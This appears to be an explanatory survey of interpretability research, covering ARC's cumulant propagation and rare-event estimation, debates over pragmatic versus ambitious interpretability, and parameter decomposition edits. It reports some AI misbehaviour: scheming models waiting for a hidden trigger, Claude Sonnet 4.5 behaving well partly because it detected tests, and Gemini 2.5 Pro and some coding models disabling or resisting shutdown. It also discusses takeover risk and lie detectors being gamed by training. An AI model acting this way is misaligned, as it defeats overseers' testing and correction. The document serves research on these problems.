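The default assumptions could be wrong, as they were for consecutive primes. ARC accepts that heuristic arguments often fail, but maintains that a better argument always exists that would correct the error. However, this helps someone relying on the estimate only if somebody finds the better argument. We can check estimates of common behaviors by sampling, but we can't do this for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and estimates of such rare events would be the most valuable.

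A former ARC researcher raises a more specific problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation of limited length has to leave out some details, most naturally those that don't affect the model's performance in training. This could leave out scheming, in which a model behaves well only to gain an opportunity to pursue other goals, because scheming might not affect that performance either. The explanation would need to include scheming without also including every other detail that doesn't affect performance. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organisation now has much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

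Other critics doubt the no-coincidence principle itself. *refuting NCP*, a set of personal research notes, argues that the principle should hold for many systems that are roughly compressible, but not in general. The formal conjecture is a strong claim, since *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, it implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

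However, ARC may not need the principle to hold for every circuit, because trained networks are compressible in at least one sense. For example, AlphaZero learned board games without training data from human players, so in principle someone could recreate its weights from the rules of the games, the training program and a random seed. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the whole training run, so it is not a practical explanation. ARC currently guesses that a useful explanation would combine several such programs, with the longer ones taking less time to run.

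In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, and compares neural networks to unexplained phenomena in physics and mathematics, which people have nearly always come to understand. But Christiano sees a less than 50% chance that explaining a network will be about as easy as training it. Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

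## Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

ARC's main way of estimating a network's average output is to follow the distribution of inputs through the layers, without running the network on any input. At each layer, the algorithm keeps a summary of how the activations vary and uses the weights to calculate the summary for the next layer. The estimate can be badly wrong if the summary leaves out something important.

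### Means and covariances

Suppose x is a random number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and let a = x and b = −x. The sum a + b is always 0, so the average of ReLU(a + b) is also 0. But we can't tell from the means and variances of a and b alone that they cancel. If we treat a and b as independent, their variances add, so a + b would be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of the ReLU of such a variable is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so we would estimate about 0.564 instead of 0.

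The covariance of two variables measures how they vary together, and for a and b it is −1. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so including the covariance gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the estimate becomes 0.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply this idea to whole networks. They study MLPs with random weights, whose inputs are independent standard normal numbers. Covariance propagation works as follows:

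1. Start with the means and covariances of the inputs. Here all the means are 0, all the variances are 1 and all the other covariances are 0.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. Apply the ReLU. Treat each neuron's incoming value as normally distributed, and calculate the mean and variance of what the neuron passes on. If the incoming value has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new mean is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.
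4. For each pair of neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is on and the probability that the second is on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer, and read off the means after the last matrix.

Step 2 is exact, but steps 3 and 4 are approximations. The output of a ReLU is not normally distributed, since it is never negative. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many small contributions is usually close to normal.

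The shortcut in step 4 is accurate when covariances are small. If two incoming values have mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.1, each neuron is on half the time, so the shortcut gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The exact answer is 0.026. With a covariance of −1, as between a and b, the shortcut gives −0.25, but the exact answer is −0.16. In a random network 256 neurons wide, covariances are typically around 1/√256, or 0.06, so the shortcut introduces little error.

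A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so it is never small. In this example, the shortcut would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.34, so step 3 calculates variances separately. When Wu and colleagues left out this refinement and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider, and the method could not compete with sampling.

### Correlations among three or more neurons

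Covariances describe only pairs of variables. Let s and t be independent random signs, each 1 or −1, and let u be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all their covariances are 0. The average of ReLU(s + t + u − 2) is 0.25, because all three are 1 a quarter of the time and the ReLU gives 0 otherwise. If u is instead minus the product, the three are never all 1 and the average is 0. The means and covariances are the same in both cases, so covariance propagation gives the same estimate, 0.107.

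Cumulants extend means and covariances to larger groups of variables. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures how three variables vary together. If all three have mean 0, it is the average of their product, which is 1 in the first case above and −1 in the second. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so they measure how far the activations are from normal.

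Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, tracks all cumulants up to some order K. Covariance propagation is the case K = 2. For higher orders, the algorithm approximates the nonlinearity with polynomials so that it can calculate the cumulants after the nonlinearity from those before it.

A layer of n neurons has about nᴷ cumulants of order K, counting repeats, so a layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues found a way to store the highest-order cumulants in a table n times smaller without changing the result, which also reduces computation by a factor of about n.

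### Results on random networks

To get a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network. In a network of width n, each run takes about n² operations per layer, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can reach the same error with a number of operations proportional to only n/ε². This holds on average over random networks with a fixed number of layers, provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The proof covers polynomial nonlinearities, although the researchers think it could be extended to others such as the ReLU. It ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show which method takes fewer operations at any particular width.

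They therefore tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases they reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. Sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

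The advantage shrinks quickly with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their experimental results roughly fit this. If that constant were 1, third-order propagation at width 256 would be about as accurate as 262,144 random samples for a network with four hidden layers, but only 512 for one with 32. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. With eight layers, fourth-order propagation already did worse than sampling.

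Cumulant propagation also often takes longer to run than sampling, even when it needs fewer operations. Wu and colleagues did little to optimise the code, and they expect that more work would fix this slowness. The problem with depth seems more fundamental, although they believe some other mechanistic algorithm could avoid it.

### Rare events

ARC would benefit most from beating sampling on rare events, but its first attempt on language models was disappointing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one to four layers and estimated how often a model would choose a particular unlikely token. They compared two approaches:

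- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its activations and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token.
- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for having favoured them. For example, if the token appears only after a word found in one of every 50,000 inputs, one could put that word in half of the test inputs and count each success as 1/25,000.

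Importance sampling did better. In two of the models, its two versions had average losses of 2.2 to 3.3 over eight kinds of text, compared with 3.8 to 6.1 for two versions of activation extrapolation. Activation extrapolation is closer to what ARC hopes to do, so this was a negative result for ARC's approach. However, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare probabilities, because it can treat activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated, like the signs s, t and u.

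The experiments on random MLPs went much better. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that its input exceeds 3. They used third-order cumulant propagation, which needed about as many operations as 5,695 random samples. Sampling that many times does worse than always guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for events of about 1 in 570,000, a hundred times rarer. It still beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

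This is good evidence that the method can estimate probabilities that sampling can't, but only for one kind of rare event. In a random network, a value exceeds 3 because many small contributions happen to add up, and low-order cumulants describe this well. A trained model that misbehaves only after a particular phrase would be a very different case.

In a critique also titled *Low probability estimation*, a former ARC researcher doubts that the approach can work on real language models. Suppose we give ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and want to know how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end in a death threat. The model could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and it is hard to see how an algorithm could account for all of them. A scheming model could also wait for a signal such as the factors of a number too large for today's computers to factorise. The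 estimated probability of that signal would be so tiny that training against it would hardly change the model. ARC accepts that this case needs a more sophisticated method, but the former researcher knows of no proposed solution.

Cumulant propagation could also be used for training, because one can calculate how its estimates change with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a small network, 8 neurons wide, to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. They minimised a mechanistic estimate of the average difference between the two networks' outputs, rather than comparing them on sampled inputs, and called this mechanistic distillation. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation, perhaps because the small network stopped being random as it learned.

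### Random half-spaces and products

ARC has also worked on simpler problems with the same difficulty. One is to estimate the probability that a random vector lies within 90 degrees of all k randomly chosen directions. The vector has a 1/2 chance of lying within 90 degrees of any one direction, so the answer would be 1/2ᵏ if these conditions were independent. But if two directions are 60 degrees apart, the chance of meeting both conditions is 1/3 instead of 1/4. The problem is equivalent to estimating how often all k neurons in a single layer are on at once.

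ARC's algorithm adds one condition at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates a function equal to 1 where all the conditions so far hold and 0 elsewhere. For each new direction, it multiplies this polynomial by the new condition and replaces the result with the closest polynomial of limited degree, because the calculation would otherwise soon become unmanageable. It then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly.

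ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this approach to other problems that involve multiplying many random factors. One is counting the solutions of a random logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Ignoring logarithmic factors, ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling on these formulas and on half-spaces. They are further behind on the permanent, a relative of the determinant, for matrices of random zeros and ones. ARC had earlier reported success with matrices of random 1s and −1s, but matching sampling on those turned out to be trivial.

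The results on these problems support ARC's view that calculation can compete with sampling. But all these problems, like random networks, lack learned structure for an explanation to describe, so the results do not show whether explanations help.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, launched a contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs. Each entry is a program that takes a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd ranks entries mainly by accuracy within a fixed limit on operations. The rules allow sampling, but ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely.

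In a warm-up round on eight-layer networks, variants of third-order propagation appeared to do best. In Phase 1, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, traces the problem to errors in the estimated means. Each layer passes these errors on at nearly full size, so they build up over 32 layers. The gain from third-order propagation fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32, and fourth-order propagation ran out of memory. One participant found that multiplying the result of covariance propagation by about 0.992 cut the squared error by roughly two thirds. Nobody has been able to derive this number. The correction is useful, but it is hard to call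 mechanistic because it was fitted to known answers.

Several of the strongest published entries combined analysis with sampling. One estimated each neuron's mean and variance, then classified neurons as almost always off, almost always on or uncertain, and concentrated its samples on the uncertain ones. Another approach sampled only the direction of the input, because doubling the input of these networks doubles their output. Two teams independently chose the same 66,048 evenly spread directions.

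A participant who writes as jamesrahenry describes how one team tested how much better the analytic methods could get by replacing every approximation in the standard formulas with the exact value. Even this version would have placed only about fifth. But the published methods may not be representative, because most of the higher-scoring entrants did not explain theirs.

The result is strong evidence against current forms of cumulant propagation on deep, fairly narrow networks. It is weaker evidence against ARC's broader conjecture, which is about the best possible algorithm, not the best one people found in a few weeks. The network's shape also matters a lot, since in jamesrahenry's own tests the depth at which sampling overtook analytic methods rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024.

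For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. A win for cumulant propagation on these networks would show that it can handle moderately deep networks if they are wide enough, but it would not solve the problem with depth.

### Why trained networks are harder

ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so an algorithm that can handle those might then track each change that training makes. Tracking these changes is much harder, because cumulant propagation relies on higher-order cumulants having little effect.

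In a random network, the effects of these cumulants mostly cancel. Suppose 10,000 groups of neurons each have a joint effect of 0.01 on an output. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Training can adjust the weights so that all the effects have the same sign, which gives a total of 100. A few high-order correlations could then matter more than all the covariances.

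Tracking every correlation is impractical because a layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 million groups of three, 175 million groups of four and 8.8 billion groups of five. ARC therefore wants to give the estimator "advice" specifying which correlations to track. This advice is the explanation π in the matching sampling principle, and an algorithm would update it at every training step. One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have come, though ARC doesn't think this idea works quite as stated.

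Simpler versions can still be useful on some trained networks. Fischer and others (2022), cited by Wu and colleagues, used covariance propagation to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They kept separate means and covariances for each class of input, so these statistics already contained some of the structure that the network had to learn. ARC's *AlgZoo* provides trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters for tests on networks that have already learned an algorithm.

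ARC has made the most progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and gradient descent trains only the second layer's. The network has a single output, with a nonlinearity at the end. Let f(x) be the value just before that nonlinearity. If we knew the mean, variance and higher cumulants of f, we could estimate the network's average output. ARC's approach has three steps:

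1. Approximate f by a polynomial in the inputs, and put the coefficients of each degree d into a table with d dimensions.
2. Give these tables to the estimator as advice.
3. Calculate the cumulants of f by multiplying the tables together in every relevant arrangement and adding up the results.

For example, if f = 3x₁ + 4x₂, there is only one table, (3, 4). Multiplying it by itself gives the variance, 3² + 4² = 25, and all the other cumulants are zero. With terms of higher degree, there are infinitely many arrangements, so the estimator has to leave some out.

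The tables are short enough to count as advice if the estimator only has to compete with sampling that uses fewer samples than there are hidden neurons. ARC also believes an algorithm could learn the tables during training, alongside the weights. The third step was still incomplete when ARC described this work in 2025. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise, it needs a quick way to recognise which arrangements are too small to matter. ARC acknowledged that even a complete algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

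## The case for practical goals over full understanding

None of the three routes has yet explained a model that people use, and many interpretability researchers think the field shouldn't wait for one that does. In 2025, Neel Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI, tests its ideas on current models and uses whatever methods work, including ones that don't examine the model's internals.

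### Why full understanding may be out of reach

Google DeepMind accepts that full reverse engineering might succeed with enough time, but has doubts. Its reasons include the reconstruction errors of SAEs and self-repair, in which other parts of a network tend to compensate when researchers ablate one. Self-repair is also a problem for parameter decomposition.

Models are also harder to explain because of how people now use them. An AI agent may run thousands of times on a single task, choosing each token partly at random and reading the results of outside tools. A perfect account of one run would leave most of this process unexplained.

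The team's overall impression is that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. Interpretability has had some success with the clear structure but has made little progress on the rest. If this is right, researchers seeking a full explanation would spend most of their effort on the long tail, where it is least rewarding.

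Some newer evidence is more encouraging. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that neurons are much easier to read than researchers had thought. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Early checks on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, suggested roughly 90%, though the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and the 90% are not directly comparable.

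Nanda replied that even if we know much of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that we know all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. The example is silly, but the objection is good, because labels for single neurons don't describe what combinations of them do.

### What partial understanding can already do

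The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Its rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and this was part of the reason it behaved well.

Anthropic's researchers compared a model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being in a test. They then subtracted that direction while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%, so the original tests had been giving false reassurance. The researchers had only a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model, and directions from SAEs worked no better than the simple one.

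The direction might also contain something about misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour the researchers found. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but considers it important to check. Still, this was a real problem with a model a company was about to release, and nothing in parameter decomposition, compact proofs or heuristic explanations could have helped with it.

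Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. In a follow-up by another group, some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

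### Measuring progress by tasks

Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it measured its progress badly. It tried to reduce reconstruction error while keeping few latents active. Lower error was clearly better, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what an SAE with that error would be good for. The team learned far more from trying to use SAEs, as in its tests on harmful prompts.

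It therefore recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a more distant goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, for example, the task could be an auditing game like the one Marks's team ran. The task can also be to predict something, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

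Success on a proxy task can be misleading. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss every carefully planned deception. The team's answer is to keep checking whether success on the task would be evidence of progress towards the goal.

The team also favours practical goals because it wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it especially values results within two to five. It would favour short feedback loops even if powerful AI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with frequent tests makes faster progress. It gives open-ended exploration about two weeks to show promise.

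The team says ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, and that researchers should judge it by its results on tasks. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026) is harsher. Its title compares the field to a faintly flavoured sparkling water. The essay describes a conversation with Stephen Casper, a policy researcher at Harvard Kennedy School, who considers mechanistic interpretability one of the least effective ways to make AI safe. The complaint is that too many papers find a correlation, or a direction for some concept such as cheating, and stop there.

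This criticism also applies to much of practical interpretability, which often produces such directions. The essay's own suggestions are closer to reverse engineering. For example, it suggests extracting circuits from large models and using them as standalone small models, because this can succeed only if the researchers have understood something.

### The replies

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading, whereas a debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

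Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks good measures of progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so the field uses weaker tests and can make them harder as methods improve. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it did so in models it had trained to be easy to interpret, which is a different task from explaining an existing model. A simpler circuit is also not yet a practical result, so this wouldn't satisfy Google DeepMind.

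A commenter on Gao's post makes a stronger argument. Most practical methods produce a signal, such as the output of a lie detector, and developers will want to use that signal to improve their models. But if they train a model against the detector, they also reward lies that the detector misses. Using the detector to choose between finished models has the same effect, but more slowly. With a deeper understanding, developers could find out why the model lies and fix the cause. Interpretability could then do much more, if anyone can achieve that understanding in time.

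Others object to choosing research by its expected impact. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher says that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true, and we can't tell from the history of science which kind of progress AI safety needs. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that treat the model as a black box. If both have to compete on the same task, whatever work improves the score will survive, whether or not it increases understanding.

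Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a language model shows what a partial explanation can miss. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found six subcomponents that give it 0.895 by themselves. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But when the researchers put back some of the omitted subcomponents in the most damaging way they could find, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A graph with 150 subcomponents still gave 0.443 under this kind of test. The six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out the parts that stop the rest of the model from predicting something else.

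Google DeepMind could reply that six subcomponents may be all someone needs to change the prediction. That is a fair reply when the results of the edit are easy to check, but it is much less reassuring when someone needs to know whether a model would ever behave dangerously.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest, and mostly about which approach the next researcher should work on. The commenter who told Gao that no human could keep all the detail of an AI system in mind also said that ambitious methods seem more likely to work on very different future systems, and wanted the field to keep pursuing those methods.

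### A backup in case existing methods fail

Christiano's argument in *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, doesn't depend on ambitious work being the best use of most researchers' time. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and divides those methods into three groups:

- Some try to shape how models generalise from their training. They could all fail if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details.
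- Some try to catch or block malicious actions. They could fail once people can't recognise such an action even when somebody points it out to them.
- Some try to detect misalignment. They can show that there is a problem, but developers would then have to fix it with methods from the other two groups.

These failures are likely to happen at the same time. If they did, society might delay dangerous AI by months or years, but probably not by decades. Christiano expects that period to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up most people's attention and AI systems producing conceptual research that looks better than it is. That would be a bad time to start a fundamentally new approach, so some people should start now.

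A commenter found it strange to ask whether today's methods will keep working when they don't fully align today's models. Christiano explained that methods "break down" when developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He also conceded that it is fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but developers will apply them badly. In that case, he said, the effort spent on ARC's project might do more good if it went into applying existing methods well.

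Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2% in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. All of these numbers are his guesses, but the basic argument is sound even if the chance of a breakdown is only 10%, because almost no current work would help in that case. The argument supports having some backup, but it doesn't show that ARC's is the right one. Christiano thinks ambitious interpretability could serve the same purpose if its explanations were reliable enough to train against, but he thinks ARC's approach is more likely to work.

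### Editing emoticons by hand

Google DeepMind's standard is a reasonable test of the new approaches, and parameter decomposition has the most results to judge. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, `:o`. The model had to predict "o" after colons that begin an emoticon but not after colons in ordinary text, so a rule that applied to every colon wouldn't work.

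They found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that responded to the first characters of emoticons and hardly to anything else, and chose one of them. They left its read direction v alone, so that it would still recognise emoticons, and replaced its write direction u:

new u = −α · (unit vector for "o").

The vector for "o" is the one the model uses to predict that token, and the number α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's activation on emoticons happens to be negative. With an activation of −4 and an α of 3, for example, the subcomponent would write 12 units in the direction of "o".

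The edit worked, and the researchers compared it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard fine-tuning method. LoRA keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains a low-rank matrix, called an adapter, to add to it. The researchers trained adapters for the same MLP matrix on either 10 or 947 examples, each containing the start of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the adapter for predicting "o" in the right place and penalised changes to the other predictions.

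They measured side effects by how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, and on text in general. Near emoticons, the adapters trained on 10 examples offered a better trade-off than the manual edit, but they offered a worse one on text in general. The adapters trained on 947 examples were better than the manual edit on both measures.

The manual edit did worse than LoRA, a simple baseline that needed only about 39,000 tokens of text, while the edit required decomposing the whole model. The researchers used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples, which gave LoRA some advantage, but a text search could probably have found emoticons too. They also scored the edit only where this subcomponent was active, so the test doesn't show how many emoticons the edit missed.

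The researchers call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also used the first editing technique they tried, and think a better choice of direction could reduce the side effects on the next layer. They think such editing is more promising where labelled examples are hard to collect or where people need to know what an edit does. That is plausible, but they would have to show it on a task where fine-tuning works poorly.

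### Erasing and swapping what a model has memorised

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the computation needed by splitting only the part of a model that handles chosen texts into subcomponents. Everything else goes into a leftover matrix. On the chosen texts, the model must work even when this matrix is removed. On other texts, the matrix stays in place, but training still penalises the use of subcomponents, which makes them less likely to interfere.

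Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this method to a model with 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors. Python programmers usually import the libraries NumPy and pandas with the lines `import numpy as np` and `import pandas as pd`, and the model had memorised both endings. The method found 248 subcomponents for these two lines. Removing the ones specific to either ending erased that ending and hardly changed predictions on other text (a KL divergence below 0.01). When they decomposed the model using only the two lines, removing subcomponents made predictions on other text much worse.

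They then tried to swap the endings by taking a numpy-specific subcomponent and a pandas-specific one, exchanging the directions they write, and adjusting for the difference in their activations. They did this for two pairs, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer. The edited model completed `import numpy as` with `pd` and `import pandas as` with `np`, including in the middle of real code. It predicted "np" and "pd" as before in unrelated contexts.

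This is better evidence than the emoticon edit that decomposition can guide precise changes, because training didn't reward the subcomponents for being swappable and the researchers tried only the two pairs they had picked in advance. But they compared the erasure only with a cruder decomposition, so we don't know whether fine-tuning would have done as well. They also acknowledge that short, memorised sequences are an easy target and that knowledge about the world would probably be much harder to remove. If a model stores something in several redundant places, the method may find only some of them.

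Vigouroux and Sharkey also extracted a small model of the kind called for in the La Croix essay. From the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, they took 1,638 subcomponents that handle CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The extraction used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. On their own, these subcomponents still predicted CSS fairly well, though they are a rough copy of the original model. Their KL divergence from it was about 0.6 on CSS, which means that they typically gave the original's predictions a little over half their original probability. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2.

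Many of these subcomponents also have other functions, so removing all of them would damage more than the model's ability to write CSS. But a few are very specific. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it makes the model worse at CSS while barely affecting its performance on other languages.

Cao and colleagues tested edits more systematically with another decomposition method. They chose sets of features from a separate SAE, removed the weight components with the strongest estimated effect on them, and measured how much those features changed compared with all the others. They repeated this for 50 sets of features and a million tokens. The effects were concentrated on the intended features, but the baseline was removing the same number of components at random, which almost any method that finds relevant weights should beat. The test also depends on the SAE's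 features being meaningful.

### Proofs and estimates

Compact proofs have been less useful in practice. The networks in the Max-of-K and group-operation work are small enough to run on every possible input, so a proof provides no information that running them wouldn't. The proofs were more useful for research, since failed ones led Wu and colleagues to networks that did not fit their explanation. Google DeepMind would count a correct prediction of that kind as a result, but would want one about a model closer to the ones people use.

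ARC's estimates have beaten sampling on rare events, but in networks with random weights. *Returning to ARC* acknowledges how far this is from a real model. Testing GPT-5.6 on randomly generated maths problems shows that it solves most of them, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how the model works, and Christiano sees no prospect of this soon.

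## Do the decompositions find parts that are really there?

A successful edit shows that a subcomponent affects the output, but almost any direction in a network's weights affects something. It is harder to tell whether the network computes with these parts or they are artifacts of the method. Even a completely invented decomposition can reproduce the network's outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues regard parts that meet all their requirements as strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

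### Ruling out invented parts

The extreme case is a lookup table, with one made-up component for each training example and one more that makes the components sum to the original weights. Parameter decomposition rules this out by requiring that fully or partly removing any combination of the unimportant components leaves the output unchanged.

A smaller example, a layer that copies its two-dimensional input, shows how the requirement works. The inputs are the five pentagon directions, and the decomposition gives each direction its own rank-one piece at full strength. Each piece copies its own direction perfectly, but the five add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so the decomposition also needs two correcting pieces that together contribute −1.5 times the identity. If both correcting pieces have an importance of 0, every input seems to need just one piece.

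The table shows what happens on the first direction when some of the supposedly unimportant pieces stay in.

| Pieces left in | Output |
|---|---|
| Its own piece | Correct |
| Its own piece and both correcting pieces | Half the right length, pointing backwards |
| All five copying pieces | 2.5 times the right length |
| Its own piece and a neighbour's | 13% too long and 15 degrees off |

Random and worst-case masks both expose these errors, so training should reject the split in favour of two pieces that serve every input.

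The last row also shows why the requirement matters for combining explanations. If someone explained two neighbouring inputs separately, using one piece for each, and then combined the explanations, they would get the wrong output on both inputs. This can't happen if a decomposition meets the requirement, but Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined this way.

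### More capacity without more parts

If the parts are artifacts of the method, their number should grow with the number of subcomponents the method starts with. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times as many starting subcomponents. In all four runs, including the original, about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 for the main run uses a different cutoff, based on average importance.) The accuracy and the number of subcomponents needed per token also stayed about the same. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all their latents, whether the dictionary held about 4,000 or 32,000.

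*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reported a kind of splitting on a toy network when the penalty on importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues now trace most of it to a technical fault. The older method let masks fall slightly below zero, so it could subtract a subcomponent as well as remove it. The splitting largely disappeared once they prevented this.

This is good evidence that dictionary size doesn't determine how finely VPD divides a network, whereas it does for SAEs. But the penalties still affect the division. According to the researchers' training advice, too weak a frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each do several unrelated things. The steady count therefore shows that VPD finds a consistent number of subcomponents once someone has chosen the penalties.

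They also checked whether parts in a small run had split in a larger one. They counted two parts as a match when their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the latents in the smaller transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest. This difference isn't decisive evidence for VPD, because its subcomponents had few close matches of any kind between runs, and a part with no match counts as one that hasn't split.

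### Different seeds give different parts

If there is one right set of parts, runs with different random seeds should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five seeds. For every part in one run, they found the most similar part in another, then averaged these similarities to get a score, which would be 1 for identical sets.

| What they compared between seeds | Average best similarity |
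|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained on the output | 0.44 |
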